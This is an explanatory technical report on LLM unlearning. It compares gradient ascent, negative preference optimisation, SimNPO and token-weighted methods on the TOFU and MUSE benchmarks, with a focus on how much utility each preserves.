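# Utility Preservation in LLM Unlearning: Measuring What a Model Still Knows After Gradient Ascent and Negative Preference Optimisation

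## What unlearning is meant to remove and what it must leave intact

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) traces the term to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang, and most of the early work to privacy law. In a large language model, the developer wants to remove one body of text and preserve everything else the model can do. Preserving the rest causes much of the difficulty, because the network's weights mix what it learned from one document with what it learned from millions of others.

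### Why developers remove data after training

Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data. This right to erasure is one of the data rights people use most. The European Data Protection Board's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists six grounds for a request, including withdrawn consent and unlawful processing, and five exceptions, including freedom of expression and the defence of legal claims.

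It is less clear how far the right to erasure extends to a trained model. The Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board about unlawfully processed training data, and the board's opinion (EDPB, 2024) left a wide range of remedies open. The law firm Fox Rothschild (2024) lists them, from a fine to erasure of the whole dataset or the model itself, and notes that an authority may consider the possibility of retraining. Velli (2024), discussing the same opinion, notes that erasure may be technically complex for a model that has learned from the data.

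Copyright holders also want material removed. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), cites the New York Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. Another motive is safety, because of what a user could do with hazardous knowledge. Filtering hazardous text out before training often fails, according to *ConceptGuard* (2026), because developers have limited control over web-scale data and over what third parties add later, and filtering out a dual-use subject also removes its harmless uses. Training the model to refuse leaves the knowledge in place for an attacker to reach. *ConceptGuard* nonetheless treats unlearning only as a candidate remedy, because current methods may just hide the knowledge they are supposed to delete.

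The clean solution would be to remove the material and retrain the model from scratch. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, call this impractical for models that cost millions of dollars in data and compute, especially when a request concerns only a tiny part of the data. Requests also keep arriving, and developers can't always handle them together. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, give the example of two people who ask for deletion 31 days apart, under a rule that gives the developer 30 days for each, so the first deadline passes before the second request arrives. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), outside auditors also lack access to the proprietary data needed for retraining.

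### One record, and the data sets and models around it

Maini and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to write profiles of fictional authors, each consisting of twenty questions with answers. One question in Carmen Montenegro's profile is about the genre she mostly writes in, and the answer is historical fiction. Suppose a developer has trained a model on her profile and those of 199 other fictional authors, and she asks the developer to make the model forget her.

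Her twenty question-answer pairs are then the *forget set*, the training examples whose influence unlearning should remove. The other authors' pairs are the *retain set*. A *hold-out set* would contain records of the same kind that the model never trained on, such as pairs about authors invented after training. It would show how the model responds to questions about an unfamiliar author, which is how it should respond to questions about Montenegro once the deletion has worked.

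The *original model* is trained on the full dataset. Applying an unlearning method to it produces the *unlearned model*. The *retrained model* is trained only on the retain set, which excludes Montenegro's record, so it is the standard that the unlearned model should match.

*Exact unlearning* means that the match is perfect. Training involves chance, in the starting weights and in the order of the data, so two honest retrainings produce slightly different models. The definition therefore compares the whole spread of models that each procedure could yield. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, write it as

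$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta') = \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R),$$

where $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model, $\Theta_R$ the retrained one, and $\mathcal{L}(\cdot)$ the probability distribution over the weights. *Approximate unlearning* asks only that some chosen distance between the two distributions stay within a tolerance. A common version comes from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much one record can sway a computation. It requires, for every set $S$ of possible models,

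$$\Pr[\Theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\Theta_R \in S] + \delta,$$

and the same with the two models swapped. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, no outcome can be more than about 10.5 per cent likelier under one procedure than under the other.

Testing even this weaker condition takes many models. A contest at the NeurIPS 2023 conference proposed training and unlearning more than 500 copies of a model, which Maini and colleagues rule out as too expensive for language models. In practice, researchers compare how an unlearned model and a retrained model answer the same questions, which is a much weaker test than the definition requires.

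### Loss, sequence probability and KL divergence

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The *next-token prediction loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The loss is near zero when that probability is close to one and large when it is close to zero. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over the training data.

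Suppose the answer about Montenegro's genre has three tokens, and the original model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The *sequence probability* is their product, 0.36. The losses are 0.11, 0.22 and 0.69, an average of 0.34. If unlearning lowers the last probability to 0.05 and leaves the others unchanged, the sequence probability falls tenfold to 0.036 and the average loss rises to 1.11. The two measures are linked because the sequence probability equals $e$ raised to minus the summed loss. Long answers get low sequence probabilities simply because they have more tokens, so Maini and colleagues take the $n$-th root for an answer of $n$ tokens, which gives 0.71 before unlearning and 0.33 after.

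Loss depends only on the token that came next. *KL divergence* compares two models' full sets of probabilities at the same point in a text:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two models' predictions agree exactly. Suppose that, on a question about another author whom the model should still know, the original model assigns a probability of 0.8 to the right next token, 0.15 to a second and 0.05 to a third. If an update swaps the last two probabilities, the loss on the right token doesn't change, but the KL divergence from the original model rises to about 0.11.

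### Why forgetting and utility need separate scores

The unlearned model should respond to the forget set as the retrained model would. It should otherwise remain as capable as it was before unlearning, and this remaining capability is its *utility*.

A model that answers "I don't know" to every question never mentions historical fiction, so it would pass a test that checks only for Montenegro's details. But it also can't answer questions about the other 199 authors or name the capital of France. The original model keeps all its utility but has forgotten nothing. A score for forgetting or utility alone would therefore give top marks to one of these two unwanted models.

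Refusing every question about the deleted material also falls short as a way of forgetting it. Yoon and colleagues point out that a model retrained without the material may still give partly correct or sensible answers about it, so a model that always refuses behaves differently from a retrained one. Lee and colleagues' results support this. They scored answers about the forget set from 0 to 100 by how much their wording overlapped with the reference answer. Retrained models still scored 33.1 on news articles and 28.9 on the Harry Potter books, compared with 63.9 and 59.4 for the original models. The retrained models' scores are the target, so a method that lowers the score to zero goes too far.

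Maini and colleagues use a stricter test, which statistically compares the probabilities that unlearned and retrained models assign to right and wrong answers. They warn that a model reduced to gibberish can also pass this test, because it assigns about equally low probabilities to both. Such a model can be detected by its low utility.

### Removing examples and removing a concept

Montenegro's request concerns one record. A developer who wants a model to lose its knowledge of biological weapons has a harder problem, because no list of documents covers the subject. Triantafillou and colleagues call the first task "untraining" and would reserve "unlearning" for the second, though *example removal* and *concept removal* are plainer names. Example removal is judged against a model retrained without the forget set, while concept removal is judged against one retrained without any examples of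 the concept. The forget set is usually only a sample of those examples, and often nobody knows where the rest are.

The expected side effects differ too. Triantafillou and colleagues use two measures. An example's memorisation score is how often models trained with it get it right, minus how often models trained without it do. Its *cross-influence* is the same difference measured on another example. If both are low for the forget set, perfect example removal changes nothing, because the model would have got those answers right anyway. If the model memorised the examples but learned little else from them, it loses only those answers. Montenegro's made-up details are probably a case of this. But if other answers depended on the deleted examples, even perfect removal damages them, and the retrained model shows the same damage. A drop in utility therefore counts against a method only to the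 extent that it exceeds the drop in the retrained model.

Removing a concept means removing more than the examples supplied, which puts neighbouring knowledge at risk. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) contrasts the Harry Potter books, which can be listed as a forget set, with the concept of Harry Potter, which is spread widely through a model. Deciding where a concept ends is partly a policy question. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget bomb-making should also lose broadly relevant chemistry, and they would not call such work machine unlearning. The distinction between removing examples and removing concepts matters in practice. Triantafillou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Goel and others in which methods built to remove examples failed catastrophically when the forget set held only part of the corrupted data.

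Researchers classify the two main methods in this report differently. *Gradient ascent* raises the loss on the forget set, and *negative preference optimisation* (NPO) treats forget examples as rejected answers. Ren and colleagues class both as attempts at real removal, based on what the methods are intended to do. Yoon and colleagues class them as suppression of outputs, because neither guarantees a match with a retrained model. The two classifications are compatible, and the second is the safer guide to what a user can rely on.

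### The TOFU and MUSE test beds

Montenegro comes from TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 4,000 question-answer pairs. A model must forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the authors (2, 10 or 20 of them). Because no real text about these people exists, the researchers know that a model could only have learned about them from TOFU. In a first batch of 50 authors, GPT-4 gave most of them birth years in the 1970s and often used "echoes" and "shadows" in their book titles. Maini and colleagues then set each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance.

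MUSE uses real text at a larger scale, with models of 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Its news part splits BBC articles at random into forget, retain and hold-out sets. In its books part, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels and the retain set is pages from a fan wiki about them, so the knowledge to keep is closely related to the text to delete. Lee and colleagues also set aside separate retain data for use during unlearning, so that no method trains on the data later used to measure its utility.

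| | TOFU | MUSE, news | MUSE, books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 2, 10 or 20 invented authors | BBC articles, 0.8 million tokens (up to 3.3 million in tests of scale) | Harry Potter novels, 1.1 million tokens |
| Retain set for scoring | the remaining authors | other BBC articles, 1.6 million tokens | fan wiki pages, 0.5 million tokens |
| Extra retain data for unlearning | none | 1.6 million tokens | 0.2 million tokens |
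| Hold-out set | none | 2.0 million tokens | 0.6 million tokens |
| Starting model | Llama-2-7B or Phi-1.5 | Llama-2-7B | ICLM-7B |

The hold-out sets let Lee and colleagues run membership inference, which guesses from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data.

Both benchmarks use a shortcut to get their retrained model. Researchers start with a model that has already been through general training and fine-tune it, that is, train it a little further, on the forget and retain sets together to produce the original model. They then fine-tune the same starting model on the retain set alone to produce the retrained one. This shortcut is sound only if the starting model never saw the forget set. Both benchmarks meet this condition, because the author profiles in TOFU are fictitious, Llama-2 came out before the BBC articles that MUSE uses, and ICLM's training data did not include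 the Harry Potter novels.

The drawback of this set-up is that the deleted knowledge is always recent and weakly established. *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from direct unlearning, which removes what a model absorbed in its general training. WMDP, a benchmark of questions on biological, chemical and cyber hazards, tests direct unlearning. It has no retrained model to compare with, and success means lower accuracy on the hazardous questions.

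In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) place TOFU and the news part of MUSE close to example removal, and group WMDP with concept removal. The books part of MUSE falls in between because its passages describe a single fictional world. On TOFU and the news data, they found that most unlearning runs barely changed how sensitive the models' weights were to the text. This would be expected if removing a few fine-tuned examples requires little change, but a method that removed nothing would produce much the same result.

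In MUSE, models retrained without the material to be forgotten lost almost no utility on the news data and gained some on the books. On questions about the retain set, they scored 55.0 on the news data, against 55.2 for the original model, and 74.5 on the books, against 66.9. Practically any utility that an unlearning method loses on these data is therefore due to the method rather than to removing the material.

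## How gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation push data out

Language models learn by *gradient descent*. At each step, the training program computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction that raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. A developer who wants the model to forget Carmen Montenegro can use gradient ascent (GA), which moves the weights along the gradient instead, so that the loss on her twenty question-answer pairs rises. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also makes her answers less likely, but its updates shrink for answers whose probability has already fallen a long way.

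### Why gradient ascent keeps pushing

Let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the sequence probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the answer $y$ after the question $x$. GA minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

the average log-probability of the answers in the forget set $D_F$. This is the ordinary prediction loss with its sign reversed. The original model learned these examples by descending the loss, so climbing it again should roughly undo the learning, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues explain in *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), the paper that introduced NPO.

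The trouble is that descent slows down as it succeeds and ascent does not. Zhang and colleagues show this with a small classifier that sorts inputs into classes. It has one weight vector $\theta_k$ for each class $k$, takes the dot product of that vector with the input $x$ to get a score, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_k = e^{\theta_k\cdot x}/\sum_j e^{\theta_j\cdot x}$. A language model's final layer does much the same, with tokens as the classes. For an input whose correct class is $l$, the gradient of the GA loss with respect to that class's weights is

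$$\nabla_{\theta_l}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}} = (1-p_l)\,x.$$

Ordinary training has the same gradient with the opposite sign. As it succeeds, $p_l$ approaches 1, the gradient shrinks towards zero and the weights settle. Under GA, $p_l$ approaches 0 and the factor $1-p_l$ grows, from 0.1 when $p_l$ is 0.9 to 0.99 when $p_l$ is 0.01. After that, every step lowers the correct class's score by nearly the same amount, however unlikely the class has become. The loss also has no minimum, because $\log p_l$ falls without limit as $p_l$ nears zero. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) notes that GA has no built-in way of stopping, so further training may quickly damage the model beyond the forget set.

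The damage spreads because other inputs depend on the same weights. A GA step of size $\eta$ on the input $x$ changes the score of another input $x'$ for class $l$ by $-\eta(1-p_l)\,x\cdot x'$. If the two inputs share no features, the dot product is zero and the score doesn't change. If they are similar, the score falls a little at every step, and the total drop keeps growing because the steps never shrink.

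Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, measured this spillover in Llama-2-7B while GA removed 5 per cent of the TOFU authors. At each step they took the dot product of two gradients, one for the GA loss and one for the prediction loss on retained data. A negative value means the GA step also makes the model worse on retained data. The same measure on the forget set fell from about 0 to −350,000, and the values for retained data followed a similar course on a similar scale. The damage was greatest between steps 20 and 40 of about 60, and it was greater in the layers nearest the input (apart from the embedding layer) than in the middle and later ones.

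Wang and colleagues blame a factor of $1/p_i$ in the GA gradient, which is $\sum_i \frac{1}{p_i}\nabla_\theta\, p_i$ for an answer with token probabilities $p_i$. This factor grows as a token becomes less likely. Their explanation fits the softmax calculation, in which the gradient of a token's probability shrinks in proportion to the probability itself. That would weaken the updates on a forgotten token, but dividing by $p_i$ cancels the effect.

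### From preferred answers to rejected ones

NPO comes from *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method for training a model on people's choices between two answers. Each example has a question, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. DPO compares the model in training with a frozen reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

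Here $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how sharply the loss responds to changes in probability. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely, and the rejected answer less likely, than under the reference model.

A forget set contains answers to reject but no preferred ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore dropped the term for the preferred answer and doubled the factor in front. In unlearning, the reference model is the original model. If $r = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is an answer's current sequence probability divided by its original one, the NPO loss is

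$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\big[\log\sigma(-\beta\log r)\big] = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\big[\log(1+r^{\beta})\big].$$

Unlike the GA loss, this one has a floor. With $\beta=0.1$ it starts at about 13.9, when $r=1$, and can't go below zero. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_F}\big[W\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],\qquad W=\frac{2r^{\beta}}{r^{\beta}+1}.$$

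GA's gradient is the same expression with $W$ fixed at 1, so NPO is GA with a weight on each example. The factor of 2 makes that weight exactly 1 at the start of training. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) uses this simpler form, computing the weight from the current model and treating it as a constant when taking the gradient.

The table gives the weights at $\beta=0.1$. It also gives the typical fall in each token's probability for a 20-token answer, to show what the ratios mean.

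| Ratio $r$ | Typical token probability, relative to the start | NPO weight $W$ | GA weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1$ | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| $e^{-10}$ | 61% | 0.54 | 1 |
| $e^{-50}$ | 8% | 0.013 | 1 |

The protection NPO offers depends on $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ makes the weight fall sooner. At $\beta=1$, it is down to 0.00009 when $r=e^{-10}$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $r^\beta$ approaches 1 for any fixed ratio, so the weight stays near 1 and NPO turns into GA. Zhang and colleagues prove that the gradients become identical in this limit and that the losses differ only by terms that don't depend on the model's parameters.

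### How fast the two methods move away from the start

Zhang and colleagues also proved a theorem about speed for a model much simpler than a language model, a two-class logistic classifier that gives class 1 the probability $\sigma(\langle x,\theta\rangle)$. The forget set has $n$ inputs in $d$ dimensions, with $n\le d$. The inputs must be linearly independent, with lengths between two positive bounds, and nearly at right angles to each other (no dot product between two of them may exceed a constant divided by $n$). The starting weights must also be bounded. Both methods run plain gradient descent on their own loss with step size $\eta$, which is at most 1 for NPO.

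The theorem measures the distance from the starting weights by how much the classifier's scores on the forget examples have changed:

$$D_t=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\langle x_i,\ \theta^{(t)}-\theta^{(0)}\big\rangle^2}.$$

After $t$ steps of GA, this distance lies between $C_1\eta t/\sqrt{n}$ and $C_2\eta t/\sqrt{n}$, so it grows linearly with $t$. For NPO, it lies between $C_1\sqrt{n}\log(C_2\eta t/n+1)$ and $C_1\sqrt{n}\log(C_3\eta t/n+1)$, so it grows logarithmically. The constants are positive and differ between the two methods, and NPO's also depend on $\beta$.

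Suppose, as a simplified case, that there is one forget example and that a step at full weight lowers its log-probability by 1. GA lowers it by 100 after 100 steps and by 1,000 after 1,000 steps. NPO with $\beta=0.1$ lowers it by about 29 after 100 steps and about 53 after 1,000. NPO is far slower, but the drop keeps growing without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. The NPO loss cannot go below zero, and it would reach zero only if the answer's probability were exactly zero, which no finite weights can produce.

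The theorem doesn't cover retained data, because its distance is defined only on the forget examples. The condition of near right angles would also be hard to meet in practice, where twenty questions about one author share many words. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on retained data separately, in a small classification task with 200 forget examples and 1,000 retain examples. GA closely matched the retrained model on the forget set within 1,200 steps, but its predictions on the retain set kept drifting away from the retrained model's, even with a *retain loss*, an added term that keeps training the model on retained data. With NPO and a retain loss, the drift was slow and levelled off.

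### Catastrophic collapse on TOFU

Zhang and colleagues then ran both methods for ten passes over the TOFU forget sets, using Llama-2-7B-chat and averaging results over five random seeds. They tracked *model utility*, a combined score for answers about the remaining authors, real authors and general facts. Their second measure was *forget quality*, the p-value of TOFU's test for whether the unlearned and retrained models respond alike on the forget set. They counted a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

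GA soon reduced utility to zero when the forget set was 5 per cent of the authors. Forget quality rose briefly and then fell too, because a wrecked model no longer resembles a retrained one. Zhang and colleagues call this *catastrophic collapse*. With 1 per cent of the authors to forget, forget quality under GA peaked at the sixth gradient step and then declined drastically. With 5 or 10 per cent, it never reached 0.05.

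Stopping early would help if a developer knew when to stop, but Zhang and colleagues found that the right moment varied from case to case with no clear pattern. In practice, developers can't use forget quality to choose the moment, because calculating it requires the retrained model that unlearning is supposed to make unnecessary.

The collapsed models produced gibberish. When asked who the first president of the United States was, the GA model kept repeating the fragment "narr". With a retain loss added, it named George Washington and then produced variations on "narrator". *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) reports the same failure in the newer Llama 3.2 1B, which repeated "always" when asked about a fictional author's parents.

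NPO's forget quality rose to a plateau and mostly stayed there. With a retain loss, the model gave fluent but wrong answers about the forgotten authors, much as one would expect from a model that had never seen their profiles. For instance, when asked to name a geology author born in Karachi, it answered Adeel Ahmed Riaz instead of Hina Ameen. With 5 per cent of the authors to forget, only versions of NPO exceeded a forget quality of 0.05. With 10 per cent, only NPO with a retain loss did so while keeping most of the model's utility.

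Later results show how much depends on that extra term, since NPO slows collapse but doesn't prevent it. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, by Zhou, Qiang and colleagues, reports that NPO's utility fell from 0.76 to 0.11 when it forgot 5 per cent of TOFU's fictitious authors, and that without a retain loss it kept no utility on either part of MUSE.

### Giving the model something else to say

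Another approach is to train the model to refuse. "I don't know" training replaces each answer in the forget set with a refusal, then trains on the new pairs as usual. DPO can also teach refusal, with the refusal as the preferred answer and the true answer as the rejected one. Unlike GA, neither method lowers a log-probability without limit, so both avoid GA's divergence.

Refusal training typically has the side effect of making a model refuse questions it should still answer. After DPO with a retain loss, Zhang and colleagues' model said it didn't know who the first president of the United States was. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this as a general weakness of the method, which can favour the refusal even on questions about retained data. Refusal training can also fail to make a model forget. In the TOFU tests in *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024),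 "I don't know" training kept a utility of 0.57, against 0.62 for the original model, but its forget quality was about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

NPO needs no refusals, but its loss doesn't specify what the model should answer instead. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so when one falls, others rise. To find out which ones rise, Li and colleagues sampled alternative answers from the original model and tracked their probabilities during unlearning. Both GA and NPO at first raised the probability of the most likely alternatives, which were mostly close in meaning to the answer being unlearned. GA went on to suppress everything, but under NPO these alternatives stayed likely.

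In one example, the original model's answer was that the fictional author Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, the answer was "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the original wording had fallen to 0.06, so a test based on that wording would count the fact as forgotten. Li and colleagues propose suppressing the model's own most confident answers along with the original one. One version does this token by token, and the other adds whole sampled answers to the forget set.

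### SimNPO

Fan and colleagues trace two further weaknesses of NPO to the reference model. At the start of unlearning, the model is identical to its reference, so $r$ is 1 and every example gets full weight. Most of the weights they measured were still close to 1 during the first pass through the data. NPO therefore begins much like GA, and utility drops early.

The other weakness is that $r$ measures how far an answer's probability has fallen from its starting point, not how likely the answer still is. NPO therefore pushes down an answer that the original model had barely memorised as hard as one it had learned thoroughly. After NPO was used to forget 5 per cent of the TOFU authors, forget quality was 0.81 on the longer half of the answers, 0.58 on the shorter half, and close to zero on the most strongly memorised ones.

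Simply deleting the reference model from the weight would leave a constant, which is GA again. Fan and colleagues instead borrowed from SimPO, a version of DPO without a reference model, and replaced $\log r$ with the answer's average log-probability per token. For an answer of $|y|$ tokens, the resulting SimNPO loss and weight are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimNPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right)\right],\qquad W'=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta/|y|}}{1+\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta/|y|}}\cdot\frac{1}{|y|}.$$

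(SimNPO's full loss also has a margin term, which is normally set to zero.) SimNPO's weight depends on the answer's current likelihood. Take two three-token answers with sequence probabilities of 0.36 and 0.036. At the start of unlearning, NPO gives both a weight of 1, while SimNPO with $\beta=1$ gives them 0.28 and 0.17, so it pushes harder against the better-memorised answer. Dividing by length also stops long answers from dominating just because they have more tokens.

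Fan and colleagues tested this reasoning by training a small GPT-2 model on random sequences drawn from ten symbols, then making it unlearn some sequences of 20 steps and others of 5. To match a model retrained without the short sequences, NPO had to reduce performance on the retained sequences more than SimNPO did.

On TOFU the gain in utility was small. With 5 per cent of the authors to forget, Fan and colleagues report the following:

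| | Model utility | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| Retrained model | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| GA alone | 0.00 | 0.000000002 |
| GA with a retain loss | 0.56 | 0.000000004 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| SimNPO with a retain loss | 0.58 | 0.99 |

The retain loss accounts for nearly all the difference in utility between GA alone and the other methods. Once GA also uses a retain loss, NPO's advantage is mainly in forget quality. The combined utility score also obscures a considerable drop in the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones on questions about the remaining authors, from 0.98 to 0.47 with NPO and 0.54 with SimNPO.

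SimNPO preserved more utility than NPO on both parts of MUSE, but the gain was much larger on the Harry Potter books than on news. On the books, the original model scored 67.0 for retained knowledge, compared with 48.3 after SimNPO and 23.7 after NPO. On news, the original scored 54.3, compared with 39.7 after SimNPO and 37.6 after NPO.

SimNPO can still unlearn the wrong part of an answer. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) applied it to flattering responses and found that the first few tokens dominated the gradient, so a model could lower the loss by dropping its opening phrases while the flattery remained. The paper proposes weighting tokens differently depending on their position in the response. *CALIBURN* (2026) criticises both NPO and SimNPO more generally for giving every token in an answer the same weight.

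### Sparing the ordinary words

Most words in a forget example do not carry the information the model should forget. In a TOFU answer that names the universities where Hina Ameen studied geology, the university names carry the information, while words like "completed her" and "at the" appear throughout the data that the model should keep. GA and NPO push down the probability of all these words. Since 2025, several methods have tried to target the informative tokens or to limit the push on each token separately.

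The simplest fix is weighted gradient ascent (WGA), which Wang and colleagues designed to cancel the $1/p$ factor. It multiplies each token's log-probability by $p_i^{\alpha}$, where $p_i$ is the token's current probability and $\alpha$ sets the strength, so tokens the model has already forgotten get almost no weight. In their tests, the harm to retained data became much smaller than the effect on the forget set. They compare this to early stopping applied to each token separately.

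In *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) separate two reasons for giving a token a large weight. *Saturation* weighting favours tokens the model hasn't yet forgotten, and *importance* weighting favours tokens that carry the facts. NPO and SimNPO both turned out to be forms of saturation weighting. To test importance weighting, they labelled the key tokens in TOFU by hand, with four people checking each example. The key tokens tended to be the less likely ones in an answer, which saturation weighting plays down. Combining the two kinds of weight preserved more of the knowledge the model was meant to keep than either did alone, but removed less of the knowledge it was meant to forget than saturation weighting did. Their practical method, SatImp, estimates importance from token probabilities, so it needs no hand labelling.

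Zhou and colleagues used ChatGPT to separate "unwanted" words from general ones and applied NPO only to the unwanted words, but utility still fell by 74 per cent. The loss on the general words rose too, because they depend on the same weights. The researchers therefore added a term that keeps training the model on the general words. They also replaced NPO with a loss that lowers the raw score of each unwanted token, since a method that acts on probabilities can succeed by raising the scores of other tokens instead. They report that this method, Targeted Preference Optimization (TPO), kept utility above 85 per cent when forgetting 1 or 5 per cent of the TOFU authors and at 70 per cent when forgetting 10 per cent.

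*Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) tested key-token labels and the saturation weight separately and together on Llama-3.2-1B. Each model was scored by how much it forgot minus how much retained knowledge it lost, with a maximum of 100. Plain GA applied only to correctly labelled key tokens scored 39.5, and WGA, which uses the saturation weight without labels, scored 41.5. Correct labels and the saturation weight together scored 86.2. The saturation weight helps by limiting how far each token's probability falls, not by finding the key tokens, which it ranked worse than chance would. Even perfect labels don't make up for the lack of such a limit.

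Their own method, Alternating Token-Weighted Unlearning (ATWU), learns the labels during unlearning. A small scoring function assigns each token a weight between 0 and 1 based on the model's internal representation of it. Training alternates between the model and this function, which is trained to give higher weights to tokens that the model can suppress without doing worse on the retain set. ATWU scored 78.1 in the same test without being given any labels.

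### How much utility current methods keep

Yüce and colleagues also ran the most useful recent comparison, because they tuned each method separately. In one task, Llama-3.1-8B forgets 10 per cent of the TOFU authors. In the other, Phi-3-Mini forgets ten real public figures from RWKU, a benchmark of knowledge that models learn in general training. A second language model scored the answers. Forgetting is the percentage fall in that score on the forget set, taking the worst result across different phrasings of a question, and damage is the percentage fall on the retain set. The GA row uses a retain loss, and the DPO row uses refusals.

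| Method | TOFU: forgetting | TOFU: damage | RWKU: forgetting | RWKU: damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 39.7 | 17.3 | 81.9 | 36.7 |
| DPO | 59.5 | 15.0 | 12.3 | 17.0 |
| NPO | 48.0 | 5.0 | 47.6 | 39.1 |
| SimNPO | 69.3 | 6.5 | 51.8 | 29.7 |
| WGA | 66.8 | 4.8 | 78.0 | 26.1 |
| SatImp | 78.6 | 3.0 | 77.3 | 29.3 |
| ATWU | 95.2 | 3.5 | 81.4 | 22.7 |

On TOFU, the token-weighted methods cause more forgetting than NPO without doing more damage. No method in the table reduces general knowledge much. The original Llama model scored 66.6 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and the unlearned models scored between 64.3 and 66.5.

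The ranking isn't settled. These are single runs, and Yüce and colleagues found that several older methods did much better with proper tuning than earlier papers had reported. One of these, RMU, disturbs the model's internal representations of the forget set instead of lowering the probability of answers. It did the least damage of any method on TOFU, at 1.3 per cent, with forgetting of 87.2.

SimNPO's ranking also depends on who tests it. Li and colleagues ran it on the same TOFU task with Llama 3.1 8B and measured a utility of 0.72, almost the original model's 0.73. But its forgetting score was only 0.18, compared with 0.57 for a retrained model, so it kept its utility largely by forgetting little. NPO did better in that test, matching the retrained model's forgetting score with a utility of 0.70. Yet when NPO had to forget only 5 per cent of the authors, its utility was only 0.57. A smaller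 deletion shouldn't do more harm, so training settings or chance probably explain part of these differences.

The RWKU results are more worrying for developers because real unlearning requests will often concern knowledge from general training. On RWKU, NPO did slightly more damage than GA with a retain loss and forgot much less. Even ATWU, which had the best balance of forgetting and retention, lost more than a fifth of its score on the knowledge it was supposed to keep.

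## How training on retained data holds the model in place

In Fan and colleagues' TOFU tests, adding a retain loss to gradient ascent (GA) saved most of the model's utility. The retain loss is one of two common *retain terms* that developers add to the forget loss. The combined objective is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{forget}}(\theta;D_F)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta;D_R),$$

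where the forget loss is that of GA, NPO or another method, $D_R$ is the retain set, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much the retain term counts. GA combined with the retain loss goes by the name *gradient difference*.

### One training step

Suppose a developer is removing ten TOFU authors, including Carmen Montenegro. The forget set has 200 question-answer pairs and the retain set has 3,800. In the procedure that Maini and colleagues introduced, each step takes a batch of 32 forget pairs and draws one retain pair at random for each of them. The program computes the forget loss on the first batch and the retain term on the second. It then finds the gradient of each, $g_u$ for the forget loss and $g_r$ for the retain term, and moves the weights against their weighted sum:

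$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,(g_u+\lambda g_r).$$

Drawing one retain pair per forget pair keeps the compute needed for unlearning proportional to the size of the forget set, as the benchmark requires. But five passes through 200 forget pairs draw at most 1,000 different retain pairs, so at least 2,800 of the 3,800 are never used. Training protects the model's knowledge of those pairs only indirectly, through what they share with the pairs it uses.

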